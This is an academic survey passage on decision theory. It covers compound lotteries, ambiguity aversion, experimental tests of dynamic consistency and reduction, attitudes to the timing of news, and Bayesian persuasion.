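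These results are not conclusive. With 65 people in each group, the data cannot rule out that the lesson halved ambiguity aversion. The correlation was bound to weaken once hardly anyone disliked compound lotteries, because attitudes toward them then varied little. Subjects taught to multiply probabilities may also infer that the experimenter wants them to value lotteries that way. Halevy had obtained a rather different result in 2012, when, according to Abdellaoui and colleagues, only 20% to 30% of the subjects remained non-neutral to ambiguity after learning to reduce compound lotteries.

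Evidence from engineers, actuaries and newly taught students suggests that Halevy's original conclusion, that failure to reduce compound lotteries is "the underlying factor of the Ellsberg paradox", is too strong. Many people who handle compound lotteries correctly still avoid unknown odds, although people who struggle with compound lotteries tend to dislike both those lotteries and unknown odds.

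### Unknown odds in the first stage

Two of Aydogan and colleagues' decks test the calibration axiom especially directly. Each deck is either all red or all black, so the first stage determines the colour drawn and there are no probabilities to multiply. The decks differ only in that the experimenters state the odds for one, which are equal, and not for the other. Subjects chose their own winning colour. If they treated their beliefs as they treat stated odds, they could choose whichever colour they thought at least as likely, and the deck with unknown odds would be worth no less to them than the one with equal odds. Yet both groups would give up 12% or 13% of a bet's value to avoid unknown odds, and essentially nothing to avoid stated ones.

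Segal's model cannot explain this difference if the two possible decks are the only things the agent is uncertain about. Recursive expected utility cannot explain it either if it treats stated and subjective odds alike. Klibanoff and colleagues' reading of the smooth model can, because it applies φ only to the unknown odds.

Halevy and Ozdenoren devised a similar case as a thought experiment. Two urns each hold two balls, which can be red or black. A person isn't told how the first urn was filled, but knows that a fair coin decided the colour of each ball in the second. Suppose that, for either urn, the person is indifferent between betting on red and on black, and also between betting that the two balls match and that they differ. The first indifference means that two red balls are as likely as two black ones, and the second means that a mixed pair has a probability of one half. The person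 therefore has the same beliefs about both urns, and a two-stage probabilistically sophisticated agent would value bets on them equally. The theory does not allow a preference for betting on the coin-filled urn.

Halevy and Ozdenoren see two ways to accommodate such a person. One is to accept that people evaluate stated and subjective uncertainty differently even when the probabilities match. But then an agent could reduce every stated lottery and still be averse to ambiguity, so a failure to reduce lotteries would no longer explain Ellsberg's choice.

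The other way is to add a stage. Suppose the disappointment-averse agent is unsure how likely the deck is to be all red, and considers chances of 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% equally plausible. Folding back then gives the bet a value of 0.310, the same as for the uniform urn, compared with 0.333 when the odds are stated. This yields a premium of about 7% without giving up Segal's approach. But the extra stage exists only in the agent's beliefs, and a theorist who can freely add stages can explain almost any dislike of unknown odds. Halevy and Ozdenoren acknowledge that there may be no natural place to stop, and that the number of stages might have to be determined within the model.

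## Do people evaluate stages separately?

Recursive explanations of ambiguity aversion assume that people fold back. Experimenters can check this with four versions of one choice, here between a sure £8 and an 80% chance of £14:

- **Outright:** the subject simply chooses.
- **After the draw:** the subject must first survive a draw with a 25% chance of success, and then chooses.
- **Planned:** the subject decides before the draw which option to take if it succeeds.
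- **One-shot:** the subject chooses between a 25% chance of £8 and a 20% chance of £14.

Someone who answers the outright and after-the-draw versions differently violates consequentialism. Answering the after-the-draw and planned versions differently violates dynamic consistency, and answering the planned and one-shot versions differently violates reduction. A recursive agent gives the same answer to the outright, after-the-draw and planned versions, but may answer the one-shot version differently.

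### Choices with known odds

Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, compared the outright and after-the-draw versions with these amounts. Each of the 377 subjects, mostly students, faced one version for real money. Asking each subject many questions and paying for one at random would have been cheaper, but it would have turned the session into a compound lottery. Interpreting the answers would then have required assuming some of the principles the experiment was meant to test.

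The draw used a grid of eight squares. Some subjects picked one square, knowing that six of the eight would lose. Others picked six squares, knowing that one would lose. The chance of surviving was 25% either way.

| Version | Subjects who chose | Share taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Outright | 48 | 56% |
| After surviving one pick | 50 | 48% |
| After surviving six picks | 46 | 52% |

Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Yet the same subjects showed a strong common ratio effect in hypothetical questions afterwards. About 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to a sure £8, and 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8.

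If survivors had counted the risk they had already faced, as Machina's account requires, their choices should have moved towards that 88%. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is a rise of about 11 percentage points. Only 4 of the 144 subjects who made a choice mentioned the past when explaining it. As a group, these subjects satisfied consequentialism and violated independence, so either dynamic consistency or reduction must have failed.

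In an earlier experiment, reported in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested four principles of dynamic choice, also with real payments and a design that presupposed none of them. They found violations of timing independence, the principle that people choose the same option whether they commit before the draw or decide after it. Timing independence is another name for dynamic consistency, which a recursive agent satisfies.

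Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, tested the same principle by having forty students bid for the right to play three decision problems, each in several versions with the same final odds. In one problem, students had a 30% chance of getting to choose between £4 and an 80% chance of £12. The average bid was £4.51 when they could choose after the draw, £2.42 when they had to plan their choice before it, and £3.92 when they chose at the start between two ready-made lotteries. The average bids followed the same order in the other two problems. A recursive agent would bid equally for the first two versions, because it plans what it would later choose.

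Hey and Paradiso suggest that people are unsure what they will want later, or like to put off decisions. Neither idea explains why students bid less for planning than for the ready-made lotteries, which also require a choice at the start. The bids are also poor measures of value. In another problem, students bid an average of £7.77 for the version with a later choice, although its best plan paid only £2.40 on average.

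Nebout and Dubois (2014), in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, tested independence and all three dynamic axioms on the same subjects. Violations of reduction and dynamic consistency depended mainly on the probabilities, while violations of consequentialism depended mainly on the size of the prizes. More than a quarter of the subjects satisfied independence but violated two of the dynamic axioms.

A single inconsistent answer can produce that combination. Suppose a subject takes the safe option in every version except the planned one. The outright and one-shot answers agree, as independence requires, but the planned answer differs from the answers to the versions on either side of it, which violates two dynamic axioms. Someone who answered all four versions by tossing a coin would have a three-in-eight chance of satisfying independence while violating exactly two dynamic axioms. Some subjects in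 this group may therefore have made errors and had no settled attitude to stages.

Two further experiments had different results on dynamic consistency. Nebout and Willinger report in *Are Non-Expected Utility individuals really Dynamically Inconsistent?* that most subjects who violated expected utility were dynamically consistent, which fits both recursive and resolute agents. Ruiz Martos (2017) found in *Individual Dynamic Choice Behaviour and the Common Consequence Effect* that reduction held throughout while dynamic consistency and consequentialism failed, which is almost the opposite of the recursive pattern.

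Ruiz Martos varied the prize on the branch that closes, and the failures were related to that prize. In *Are Bygones Bygones?* the closed branch always paid nothing, so subjects had less to look back on. Recursive preferences may describe some people in some of these trees, but the experiments do not show that reduction is the axiom people usually give up.

### Choices with unknown odds

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) studied 157 subjects in Rotterdam. A bag held 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd cards, 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The 100 even cards had the same mix of colours. Subjects chose a colour for odd cards and a colour for even cards, and won €10 if the card drawn matched their choice.

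Betting on red in both cases wins with 66 of the 200 cards. Betting on blue for odd numbers and yellow for even ones wins with exactly 67, whatever the proportion of blue to yellow, so this hedge removes the ambiguity and is worth 5 cents more. The experimenters then announced whether the card was odd or even and let subjects choose again. Once subjects know this, the hedge no longer works, so an ambiguity-averse subject who looks only ahead will switch to red, while a dynamically consistent one will keep the original colour.

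A separate bet on a similar bag of 100 cards showed which subjects were averse to ambiguity and what each subject would choose without an earlier stage.

| Subjects | Number | Violated dynamic consistency | Violated consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-averse | 51 | 47% | 26% |
| Ambiguity-neutral | 66 | 21% | 21% |

Of the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who had hedged, 17 switched to red and 4 kept their colour. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that a descriptive theory of ambiguity aversion should give up dynamic consistency. They report that Dominiak and co-authors found similar rates in 2012.

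The result counts against Machina's approach but is much weaker evidence about recursive preferences, because subjects did not know that they would hear the parity of the card and choose again. An agent with recursive preferences who expected only one stage would also hedge and then switch to red after an unexpected announcement.

If the agent instead treated the parity as a first stage, it would fold back and choose red in both cases from the beginning. Forty-three subjects chose red in both cases. Bleichrodt and colleagues regard this as a mistake, probably a shortcut by people who found the hedge too complicated. They may be right, but folding back would lead to the same choice, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is correct.

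A different design gave more mixed results. Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, had subjects divide a sum of money twice, with an ambiguous event after each decision. A significant proportion behaved like resolute, sophisticated or expected-utility agents, and so were not inconsistent.

### How often investors see their results

Other experiments vary how often people receive news and measure how much risk they take. Dillenberger cites three of these as motivation for the theory of one-shot resolution. In one, published in 1997, Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters found that students invested less in a risky asset when they evaluated its results more often. In another, published in 2005, Michael Haigh and John List repeated the experiment with professional traders and found a stronger effect.

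In both experiments, people who saw their results more often could also adjust their investments more often, so the effect might have come from the extra decisions. Charles Bellemare and co-authors removed this difference in 2005. Each subject committed in advance to investing one fixed amount in each of three periods. One group heard the outcome after every draw, and the other heard only the final result. The group that heard every outcome still invested less.

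Expected utility over final wealth cannot explain this, because the news changes neither the odds nor the subjects' options. A recursive agent who prefers one-shot resolution would behave this way. So would Benartzi and Thaler's loss-averse investors, who judge each gamble apart from the rest of their wealth (narrow framing).

A hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning 190 or losing 100 shows how close the two explanations are. The narrow framer counts losses double, and the recursive agent is the disappointment-averse one from earlier sections. The table shows how much accepting the bet changes each agent's evaluation. An agent refuses when the number is negative.

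| What the agent is offered | Recursive agent | Narrow framer |
|---|---|---|
| Two bets, with news after each | −6.7 | −10 |
| Two bets, with news only of the total | 32 | 40 |
| One bet, decided at the same moment as a larger risk | 45 | −5 |
| One bet, decided the day after the larger risk | −3.3 | −5 |

Both refuse the two bets when they will hear each result but accept them when they will hear only the total, so feedback experiments cannot distinguish one from the other.

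The larger risk in the last two rows could distinguish the recursive agent from the narrow framer. Suppose the agent already faces an even chance of gaining or losing 1000. If one announcement settles both this risk and the small bet, the larger risk alone determines whether the recursive agent is elated or disappointed. The recursive agent therefore values the small bet at its average payout of 45 and accepts it. If the bet is settled at a separate stage, the recursive agent refuses it. The narrow framer refuses the bet in both cases because it ignores the larger risk.

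An experimenter could run this test by changing only whether people learn two independent results together or separately. The test would not distinguish recursion from some forms of narrow framing, since some people may add up whatever results they learn on the same day.

### Early, late, all at once or piece by piece

Investment choices are indirect evidence about a taste for news, so other experimenters let subjects choose how to learn a result they cannot change. In *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2020) had 125 students each pick one of three boxes, some of which held $10. In two problems, the boxes opened a minute apart, and students chose whether their own box would open first or last. In the other two, all the boxes opened together, either immediately or after two minutes.

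With one prize, opening the other boxes first brings good news gradually or bad news all at once, because the chance of winning either rises from a third to a half or drops to zero. With two prizes, the chance either falls from two thirds to a half or rises to certainty.

| Prizes | Boxes open | Chose the later option | Disappointment-averse recursive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One by one | 59% | Would pay 33 cents to avoid it |
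| Two | One by one | 40% | Would pay 33 cents to avoid it |
| One | Together | 36% | Indifferent |
| Two | Together | 38% | Indifferent |

Most students preferred early news when the boxes opened together, but most were willing to wait for gradual news when there was one prize. About a third would not switch from their preferred option even for 50 cents. A preference for one-shot resolution cannot explain the 59%. The 2024 version of the paper shows that Kreps and Porteus's model cannot explain why the same person would want gradual news with one prize but not with two, because the model requires the same attitude in both problems.

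Gul and colleagues propose that people give extra weight to the best and worst moments along the way. With one prize, gradual news gives some losers a moment of hope. But the students' preferences varied widely: 19% always preferred early news, 16% were always indifferent, and only 12% preferred gradual news with one prize and early news in the other three problems.

Other direct tests also give little support to a general dislike of gradual news:

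- Zimmermann (2015), in *Clumped or Piecewise?*, let the sum of three dice decide a lottery. About 45% of subjects wanted all three thrown on the first day, 24% wanted all three on the third, and 31% wanted one a day.
- Nielsen, in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, found no aversion to gradual resolution. Subjects paid to delay the result when the problem looked like a compound lottery, and paid to hear it sooner when it looked like information about something already decided.
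- Zarate-Pina (2021), in *Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity*, found the opposite for known odds. A majority strictly disliked gradual resolution whether the chance of winning was 10%, 50% or 90%. When the odds were unknown, most people liked gradual resolution if they were unlikely to win and disliked it otherwise.

Part of the conflict may come from how the uncertainty is presented. In *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* (2024), most subjects chose to learn an uncertain value gradually but an uncertain probability all at once, for both gains and losses. Standard theories, including Kreps and Porteus's, treat these as the same problem. The paper attributes the difference to people caring about the process of taking in information. If so, choosing to learn gradually may reflect only how someone likes to take in information, not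 how they value a compound lottery.

People also care about the kind of news they get. *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* found that people with an even chance of winning prefer news that is more decisive when it is good, whereas the students with one prize among three boxes favoured gradual news that was decisive only when bad. An agent can prefer one-shot resolution and still share the first preference. Suppose the disappointment-averse agent has an even chance of winning 1. It values the lottery at 0.314 if early news reveals a win a quarter of the time and otherwise lowers the chance to a third, but at 0.300 if the news reveals a loss a quarter of the time and otherwise raises the chance to two thirds. The lottery is worth 0.333 if resolved all at once, so the agent would never choose gradual news over immediate news, whereas most of those students did.

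### Behaviour and rationality

These frequencies don't show whether it is rational to evaluate stages separately. Even if most people misjudged a compound probability, the correct probability would be the same. *Are Bygones Bygones?* explicitly considers only whether the separability principle describes behaviour. Hey and Paradiso ask whether timing independence can remain a norm if people's preferences violate it, but a violation alone cannot show whether the norm or the choice is wrong.

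Mongin (2017) argues that experiments can still contribute to the normative question if they collect reasons as well as choices. In the 1970s, a few researchers inspired by Allais devised ways to elicit subjects' reasons for their choices and drew conclusions about rationality from those reasons. Mongin recommends that decision theorists take up this method again. For compound lotteries, experimenters would show subjects that their planned and one-shot answers conflict although the odds are the same, then ask whether they stand by both. Subjects who withdraw an answer have probably made an error. But if they keep both and can say why the extra stage matters to them, theorists of rational choice have to assess that reason.

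## What does giving up reduction cost?

Anyone who defends an extra stage of a lottery as a reason for choice must also account for the drawbacks of acting on that reason. The recursive agent carries out its plans, but it sometimes pays for things that change neither its prizes nor its odds, and sometimes refuses free information.

### A fee for the same odds

The disappointment-averse recursive agent values the Allais gamble at 381 in two draws and 444 in one. Suppose it holds the two-draw version and someone offers to run both draws out of sight and announce only the final prize. If the agent regards this as a single stage, it will pay up to 63 for it. At a fee of 50, it ends up with either 3950 instead of 4000 or −50 instead of 0. If only final outcomes count, refusing is better however the draws come out.

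The offer is still not a money pump. The seller would have to give the two-draw version back to the agent before charging a second fee, and the agent would demand at least 63 to accept it. Folding back assigns every compound lottery one value, and the agent accepts only trades that raise the value of what it holds, so no series of trades can return the agent to its original lottery with less money. But the seller can charge once for every gradual gamble the agent comes to hold. A seller who also controls how news reaches the agent could do more damage.

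The best reply is that an agent who pays to avoid the extra stage gets something it wanted, just as a traveller who pays more for a direct flight avoids a layover but lands at the same airport. This reply works only if the agent has a good reason to dislike the stage, and it commits the agent to caring about more than money and probabilities.

The agent also cannot keep such losses small in every tree unless it is nearly an expected-utility agent. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* measures a failure of reduction by the change in probabilities that would correct it. It proves that continuous preferences with a best and a worst sure prize are close to expected utility if small corrections are always enough. The disappointment-averse agent is indifferent between a 20% chance of 4000 in two draws and a 17.4% chance in one, so the correction is 2.6 percentage points. In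 the long coin series described earlier, the correction approaches 50 points.

### Refusing free news

An expected-utility agent never loses by receiving free information. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued for the converse: anyone who violates independence will turn down free information in some situation. The Allais numbers give an example:

- **Start (choice).** Hear the result of the first draw before choosing, or don't.
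  - **Hear (chance).** With probability 0.75 the agent gets nothing.
    - **With probability 0.25 (choice).** Take 3000, or take an 80% chance of 4000.
  - **Don't hear (choice).** Commit to the 3000 or to the gamble, and learn only the final prize.

The last row of the table adds a third possibility, in which someone makes both draws in advance and tells the agent both results.

| News before choosing | What the agent does | Value |
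|---|---|---|
| None | Commits to the gamble | 444 |
| First draw | Takes the 3000 if the draw succeeds | 429 |
| Both draws | Takes the 4000 if the gamble would win, or the 3000 if only the first draw succeeds | 543 |

The agent would pay up to about 16 to avoid hearing the first result by itself. Partial news lowers value when the loss from the extra stage is larger than the gain from better planning. If hearing early also raised the sure prize from 3000 to more than 3111, the agent would accept the news.

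The agent dislikes the announcement itself. If it will hear the first result anyway, it is indifferent between committing before the announcement and choosing afterwards. Committing to the gamble would then be worth 381, so it takes the 3000 in both cases.

Wakker's general proof treats hearing the news as identical to choosing a one-stage mixture, which assumes reduction. Without that assumption, the conclusion fails for some agents. Suppose an agent has β = −0.5, which gives disappointment half weight, and the gamble's prize is changed to 3500. The agent prefers the gamble to a sure 3000 (3111 against 3000), but in a single draw it prefers a 25% chance of 3000 to a 20% chance of 3500 (1200 against 1167), which violates independence. It still welcomes the news, because it would gamble after a successful first draw, and folding back gives that plan a value of 1244, compared with 1200 for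 the better single draw.

But in some other problems, such an agent prefers partial information to complete information. Dillenberger showed, in answer to Safra and Sulganik, that the only recursive agents who always value complete information most are those who prefer one-shot resolution. This and the matching result for gradual resolution imply that every recursive agent outside expected utility sometimes turns down free information. Some prefer no information to partial information, and others prefer partial information to complete information. An agent that did neither would be indifferent to the number of stages in a lottery, and so would satisfy reduction.

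### Is refusing news always a fault?

Wakker required that news leave everything else the agent cares about unchanged, and wanted the description of the outcomes to include reasons such as fear of bad news. For a recursive agent, news also changes the number of stages, so the agent can reject this condition. Wakker acknowledged that his defence might look circular, and that one could read it as a proposal about how to set up decision theory.

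Three commentators replied the following year. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, pointed out that the refusal depends on both options using the same first draw. If the 3000 and the gamble each have their own 25% draw, and the agent can hear both results before choosing, it can pick an option whose draw succeeded. The news then raises the value of its position from 444 to 800. Sobel nevertheless thought one possible refusal was enough to challenge the rationality of violating independence.

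In the same commentaries, David Kelsey described someone who may carry a gene that kills at around forty, and who declines a test to avoid living with the knowledge. Kelsey doubted that this was irrational, and thought that a principle of never refusing information should follow from more basic assumptions. Wakker answered that the person should be indifferent to the test if the knowledge affected no later action or utility. He suspected that Kelsey's example involved a change in utilities.

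*Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill, 2020) offers a different defence, for agents who face unknown odds. An investor knows that a drug trial has a one-third chance of a regular result, but does not know how the rest divides between good and bad. As in Ellsberg's example, the investor would rather bet on "good or bad" than on "regular or bad", but would rather bet on "regular" than on "good". If the company then reports that the result was not bad, both choices become the same choice between regular and good. An investor who looks only ahead and keeps to the original plans therefore cannot have favoured good in the first choice and regular in the second.

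Hill replies that this argument assumes the investor expected to hear only whether the result was bad. If the company might also report nothing, each bet is a plan for more than one contingency. The investor may prefer "regular or bad" after hearing that the result was not bad, and "good or bad" after hearing nothing. In that case, dynamic consistency does not determine how the investor ranks the bets at the start. Hill constructs beliefs, with a two-thirds chance of no report, that support Ellsberg's choices in this way. If the investor does expect to hear only whether the result was bad, dynamic consistency requires a rectangular set of priors, which rules those choices out.

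Hill argues that agents turn down information only when accepting it would compromise other information they expected to receive, so the information has an opportunity cost and is not really free. This defence does not cover the disappointment-averse agent in the Allais tree, who expected no other news before choosing and refuses the information out of dislike for the additional stage.

### Which tree does the agent face?

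Suppose someone offers to buy the Allais gamble for 400. The agent sells if the gamble resolves in two draws and keeps it if it resolves in one. For any offer between 381 and 444, the agent needs to know whether there are one or two draws, as well as the final odds, to decide. The ice-cream vendor likewise needed to know the order of the weather and the crowd.

Irving LaValle, the third commentator on Wakker, raised two difficulties of this kind. One is that an agent who violates independence cannot cut off a decision tree at a convenient point and summarise the rest as an outcome. LaValle wrote that such an agent could trust its choice only if the tree covered everything relevant in "the future of the universe". This objection applies to agents who compare whole plans by their final odds. A recursive agent can cut the tree, because compound independence lets it replace any later part with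 a certainty equivalent. To do so, it needs to know how many stages that part contains.

LaValle also objected that theories that treat uncertainty within a state of the world differently from uncertainty between states leave open how a decision maker should allocate the sources of uncertainty. Recursive preferences raise a similar question about stages, since the agent's valuation depends on which sources of uncertainty share a stage. The natural reply is that the tree records when the agent learns things, which is a matter of fact, so if two analysts draw different diagrams of the same sequence of announcements and reach different values, at least one diagram is wrong. This reply works well for results published on different days. It is less helpful for a slot machine whose reels stop half a second apart, so the agent still needs a rule for what counts as a stage.

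### Arguments from dominance

The philosopher R. A. Briggs argued in 2015 that violating the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for uncertain events, can lead an agent to a strategy that is worse than an available alternative in every state of the world. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, asks exactly which premises such arguments need. Two appear in every version:

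- **Prospect guidance:** a rational agent does not follow a plan if it prefers the prospect of another available plan.
- **Preferential invulnerability:** rational preferences never force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality, in any possible situation.

Gustafsson derives a weak form of independence from these alone. If an agent prefers X to Y, it does not prefer a mixture of Y and Z to a mixture of X and Z with the same probabilities. The proof uses a tree like Allais's. An agent that prefers the 3000 to the gamble, but prefers the plan to gamble over the plan to take the 3000, violates prospect guidance whatever it does.

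The recursive agent does not have those preferences, because in the tree it prefers the plan to take the 3000. It prefers the gamble only when a single draw determines the outcome, and neither plan in the tree offers a single draw. The weak form of independence follows from compound independence because the prizes in Gustafsson's mixtures can themselves be lotteries.

Gustafsson's argument against Allais's original choices assumes that when two mixtures share a part, replacing that part never reverses a strict preference between them. It also assumes continuity of strict preference and equiprobable dominance. Continuity of strict preference means that an agent who prefers X to Y still prefers X after every outcome of X becomes slightly worse. Equiprobable dominance means that an agent prefers one prospect to another if their final outcomes can be paired so that the two outcomes in each pair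 are equally probable and the first prospect's outcome is better.

| Form of independence | Premises | Position of the recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Prospect guidance, preferential invulnerability | Satisfies it for two-stage mixtures |
| Replacing a shared part | The same, plus continuity of strict preference and equiprobable dominance | Satisfies it for two-stage mixtures, but violates dominance |
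| Full | The same, plus completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance principle | Satisfies it for two-stage mixtures, but violates dominance |

Gustafsson shows that the first two forms are too weak to yield expected utility even with the other standard axioms.

The argument against Allais's choices also treats his one-stage gambles as equivalent to mixtures of lotteries. That step is reduction, and the recursive agent can reject it. Equiprobable dominance is harder to escape, because the agent violates it whenever it pays for one-shot resolution. In fact, dominance and continuity of strict preference together lead back to reduction:

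1. Suppose an agent strictly prefers one draw to two draws with the same final odds.
2. By continuity, it still prefers the single draw after every prize in it becomes slightly worse.
3. By dominance, it prefers the two draws to that worsened single draw, which contradicts step 2.

The same reasoning rules out a strict preference for two draws, so an agent with complete preferences must be indifferent between any two prospects with the same final odds.

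Gustafsson argues that even risk-averse people should accept dominance, and notes that Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's choices, accepts a stronger principle. A recursive agent can instead apply dominance only to changes of prizes within a fixed tree. Folding back always satisfies this restricted principle, because lowering any prize the agent has a chance of winning lowers the value of the whole tree.

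The full principle is also less neutral than it looks. Zimper (2008), in *Revisiting independence and stochastic dominance for compound lotteries*, proves that once reduction holds, independence is equivalent to respecting first-order stochastic dominance among compound lotteries at every level of compounding. Someone who already doubts reduction will see little new in an argument from dominance over final outcomes. But the principle is attractive in its own right, and an agent who rejects it and pays the fee knowingly chooses to have less money in every case.

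### Many gambles at once

Some of these drawbacks shrink when the agent faces many gambles together. In *Large Compound Lotteries* (Boston College working paper, 2021, revised 2023), Safra and Segal compare multiplying out the probabilities with folding back. Outside expected utility the two rankings differ, and each can seem to violate some kind of stochastic dominance. But under certain conditions, the two methods agree on almost any pair of compound lotteries if the agent faces enough copies of them.

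A rough calculation for the disappointment-averse agent shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent holds many independent copies of the Allais gamble, with all the first draws on one day and all the second draws on the next. Good and bad luck largely cancel out within each day, so each day's risk is small relative to the total value at stake. To have everything resolved at once, the agent would pay 63 for a single gamble, about 16 per gamble for 100 copies, and about 1.6 per gamble for 10,000 copies. The total fee still rises from about 1,600 for 100 copies to about 16,000 for 10,000, but it becomes a negligible share of the value at stake.

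This depends on the copies sharing their stages. If each gamble finishes before the next begins, the disappointment-averse agent with linear utility values each one at 381 and would pay 63 each time to have it resolved in a single draw, however many gambles follow. The agent evaluates the stages separately, so good luck in one cannot offset bad luck in another.

Aversion to unknown odds can also survive repetition. Safra and Segal (2020), in *A Lot of Ambiguity*, find conditions under which ambiguity aversion disappears over a sequence of unrelated ambiguous situations, and others under which it does not. Suppose an agent bets on red in 100 separate urns, each with between 25% and 75% red balls, and always assumes the worst case. If the urns could all be 25% red, the agent still counts on winning only a quarter of its bets.

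The repetition result therefore helps most with large portfolios that resolve together, such as an insurer's policies over the same year. It helps little when someone faces a few large gambles one after another. The agent must also still know which decision tree they are in to tell which gambles share a stage.

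## Can others steer such an agent by choosing what it learns and when?

The disappointment-averse recursive agent values the same odds differently under different announcement schedules, so whoever sets the schedule can influence its choices. Economists study this kind of influence as persuasion, or information design. The standard theory assumes that information matters to people only because it helps them choose.

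### Persuading an expected-utility agent

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a sender who decides what a receiver will learn but cannot distort or hide the result. In their example, a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its outcome to a judge. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She therefore always acquits with no evidence, and convicts 30% of the time with complete evidence.

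The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that reports guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. A defendant reported guilty then has a 50% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor only by requiring that the judge's possible beliefs after the report, weighted by their probabilities, average to her initial 30%. The best investigation can be found by plotting the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief and stretching a string tightly over the top of the graph. The string's height at 30% is the highest expected payoff the prosecutor can achieve. The nearest points on either side of 30% where the string touches the graph are 0% and 50%, and these are the beliefs the investigation should produce.

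The judge is no worse off for listening, since she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, just as she would by acquitting everyone. The general reason, given in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026), is that a standard receiver can always ignore the signal and act as they would have without it. It also wouldn't matter if the prosecutor released the evidence in instalments, as long as the judge ruled only at the end.

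### Changing only the schedule

The recursive agent values a 20% chance of 4000 at 444 if it will hear the result in one announcement, but at 381 if it will hear the result of a 25% draw and then of an 80% draw. It therefore prefers the gamble to a sure 400 only under the first schedule. Someone who controls only the announcements can determine which option the agent chooses by truthfully promising one schedule or the other. The agent has no use for the news, because it has nothing left to decide when the news arrives.

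Other schedules with the same odds give other values:

| How the agent learns the result | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|
| One announcement | 444 |
| Half of all wins announced early, the rest later | 433 |
| A 25% draw, then an 80% draw | 381 |
| Two equally hard draws (45% each) | 332 |
| Ten equally hard draws (85% each) | 200 |
| A 40% chance of entering a very long series of fair tosses | Close to 0 |

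Early news that confirms a win harms this agent little, whereas early news that rules out a win harms it much more. Among schedules with only one early announcement, the worst is one in which the agent must win two equally hard draws. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method can be used to show this by plotting the agent's elation and disappointment against its chance of winning after the announcement, then pulling a string tight underneath the graph instead of over it.

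The discloser cannot raise the value above 444, because this agent always values a gamble at least as highly when it is resolved in a single stage. For an agent that gives disappointment half weight (β = −0.5), splitting the gamble into the 25% and 80% draws raises its value from 1333 to 1422. A discloser could use that schedule to make the agent turn down a sure 1400.

More generally, a discloser can use useless news to steer an agent that violates reduction, even if the agent satisfies independence within every stage. Two schedules with the same final odds then have different values, so the agent will choose one of them over a sure amount between those values but reject the other. For example, the convex Kreps–Porteus agent would choose its toss for 100 over a sure 40 if the discloser promised the result today (worth 50), but would take the 40 if the discloser promised the result tomorrow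 (worth 25).

Unlike the judge, the recursive agent can lose from disclosure. With the two-step schedule it ends up with 400, whereas a single announcement would have given it a gamble it values at 444.

### Liking or disliking news for itself

In *Intrinsic Preference for Information*, Grant, Kajii and Polak treat attitudes to news as similar to attitudes to risk. A person knows what they will believe tomorrow unless they expect news, in which case they face a lottery over beliefs. More informative news spreads those beliefs further apart, so liking information for its own sake resembles liking risk.

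Few agents outside expected utility like early news in every case. In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Non-Expected Utility Models*, Grant, Kajii and Polak (1997) found that requiring agents to always weakly prefer early resolution almost reduces recursive models with betweenness or rank dependence to Kreps and Porteus's model. The disappointment-averse agent fails this requirement because it would rather hear nothing early than hear only the first draw.

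Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, ask what a well-meaning adviser should tell a person whose beliefs directly affect their well-being. The person's utility depends on their action and on their belief when they act, and the adviser commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. Lipnowski and Mathevet also distinguish intrinsic from practical attitudes to news. For example, a speaker who dislikes hearing about typos just before a talk may still want to hear about them if there is time to fix them.

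If a person dislikes news in itself but may need it, an adviser can do as well as possible by only recommending actions. This is surprising because such a person may not follow a recommendation. Suppose a person starts out 60% sure of some fact, and would accept an option at that level but refuse it if 10% or 90% sure. If the adviser replaces the messages that would make the person 10% or 90% sure with "refuse", the person learns nothing and accepts. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that this never happens when the recommendation comes from a policy that is best for the person, but they warn that the result may not hold if the adviser has different interests.

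Like Kreps and Porteus's agent, their person averages utility over possible beliefs, but the disappointment-averse agent does not. Newer work changes other parts of the model. In *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022), the value of an action can depend non-linearly on beliefs. In *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026), the information changes the receiver's attitude to risk, and the sender may aim at that attitude rather than a particular action. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies when a sender gains by splitting disclosure into steps, but its receivers maximise expected utility and depart from Bayes' rule. Disclosing in steps can therefore work by distorting their beliefs, whereas the disappointment-averse agent has correct beliefs at every step.

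### An audience that wants suspense

Entertainers also control what people learn and when, and their audiences often want gradual news. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) say that a period has more suspense if the next period's beliefs have a higher variance, and more surprise if the current belief is further from the previous one. They work out how to reveal information over time to maximize either one.

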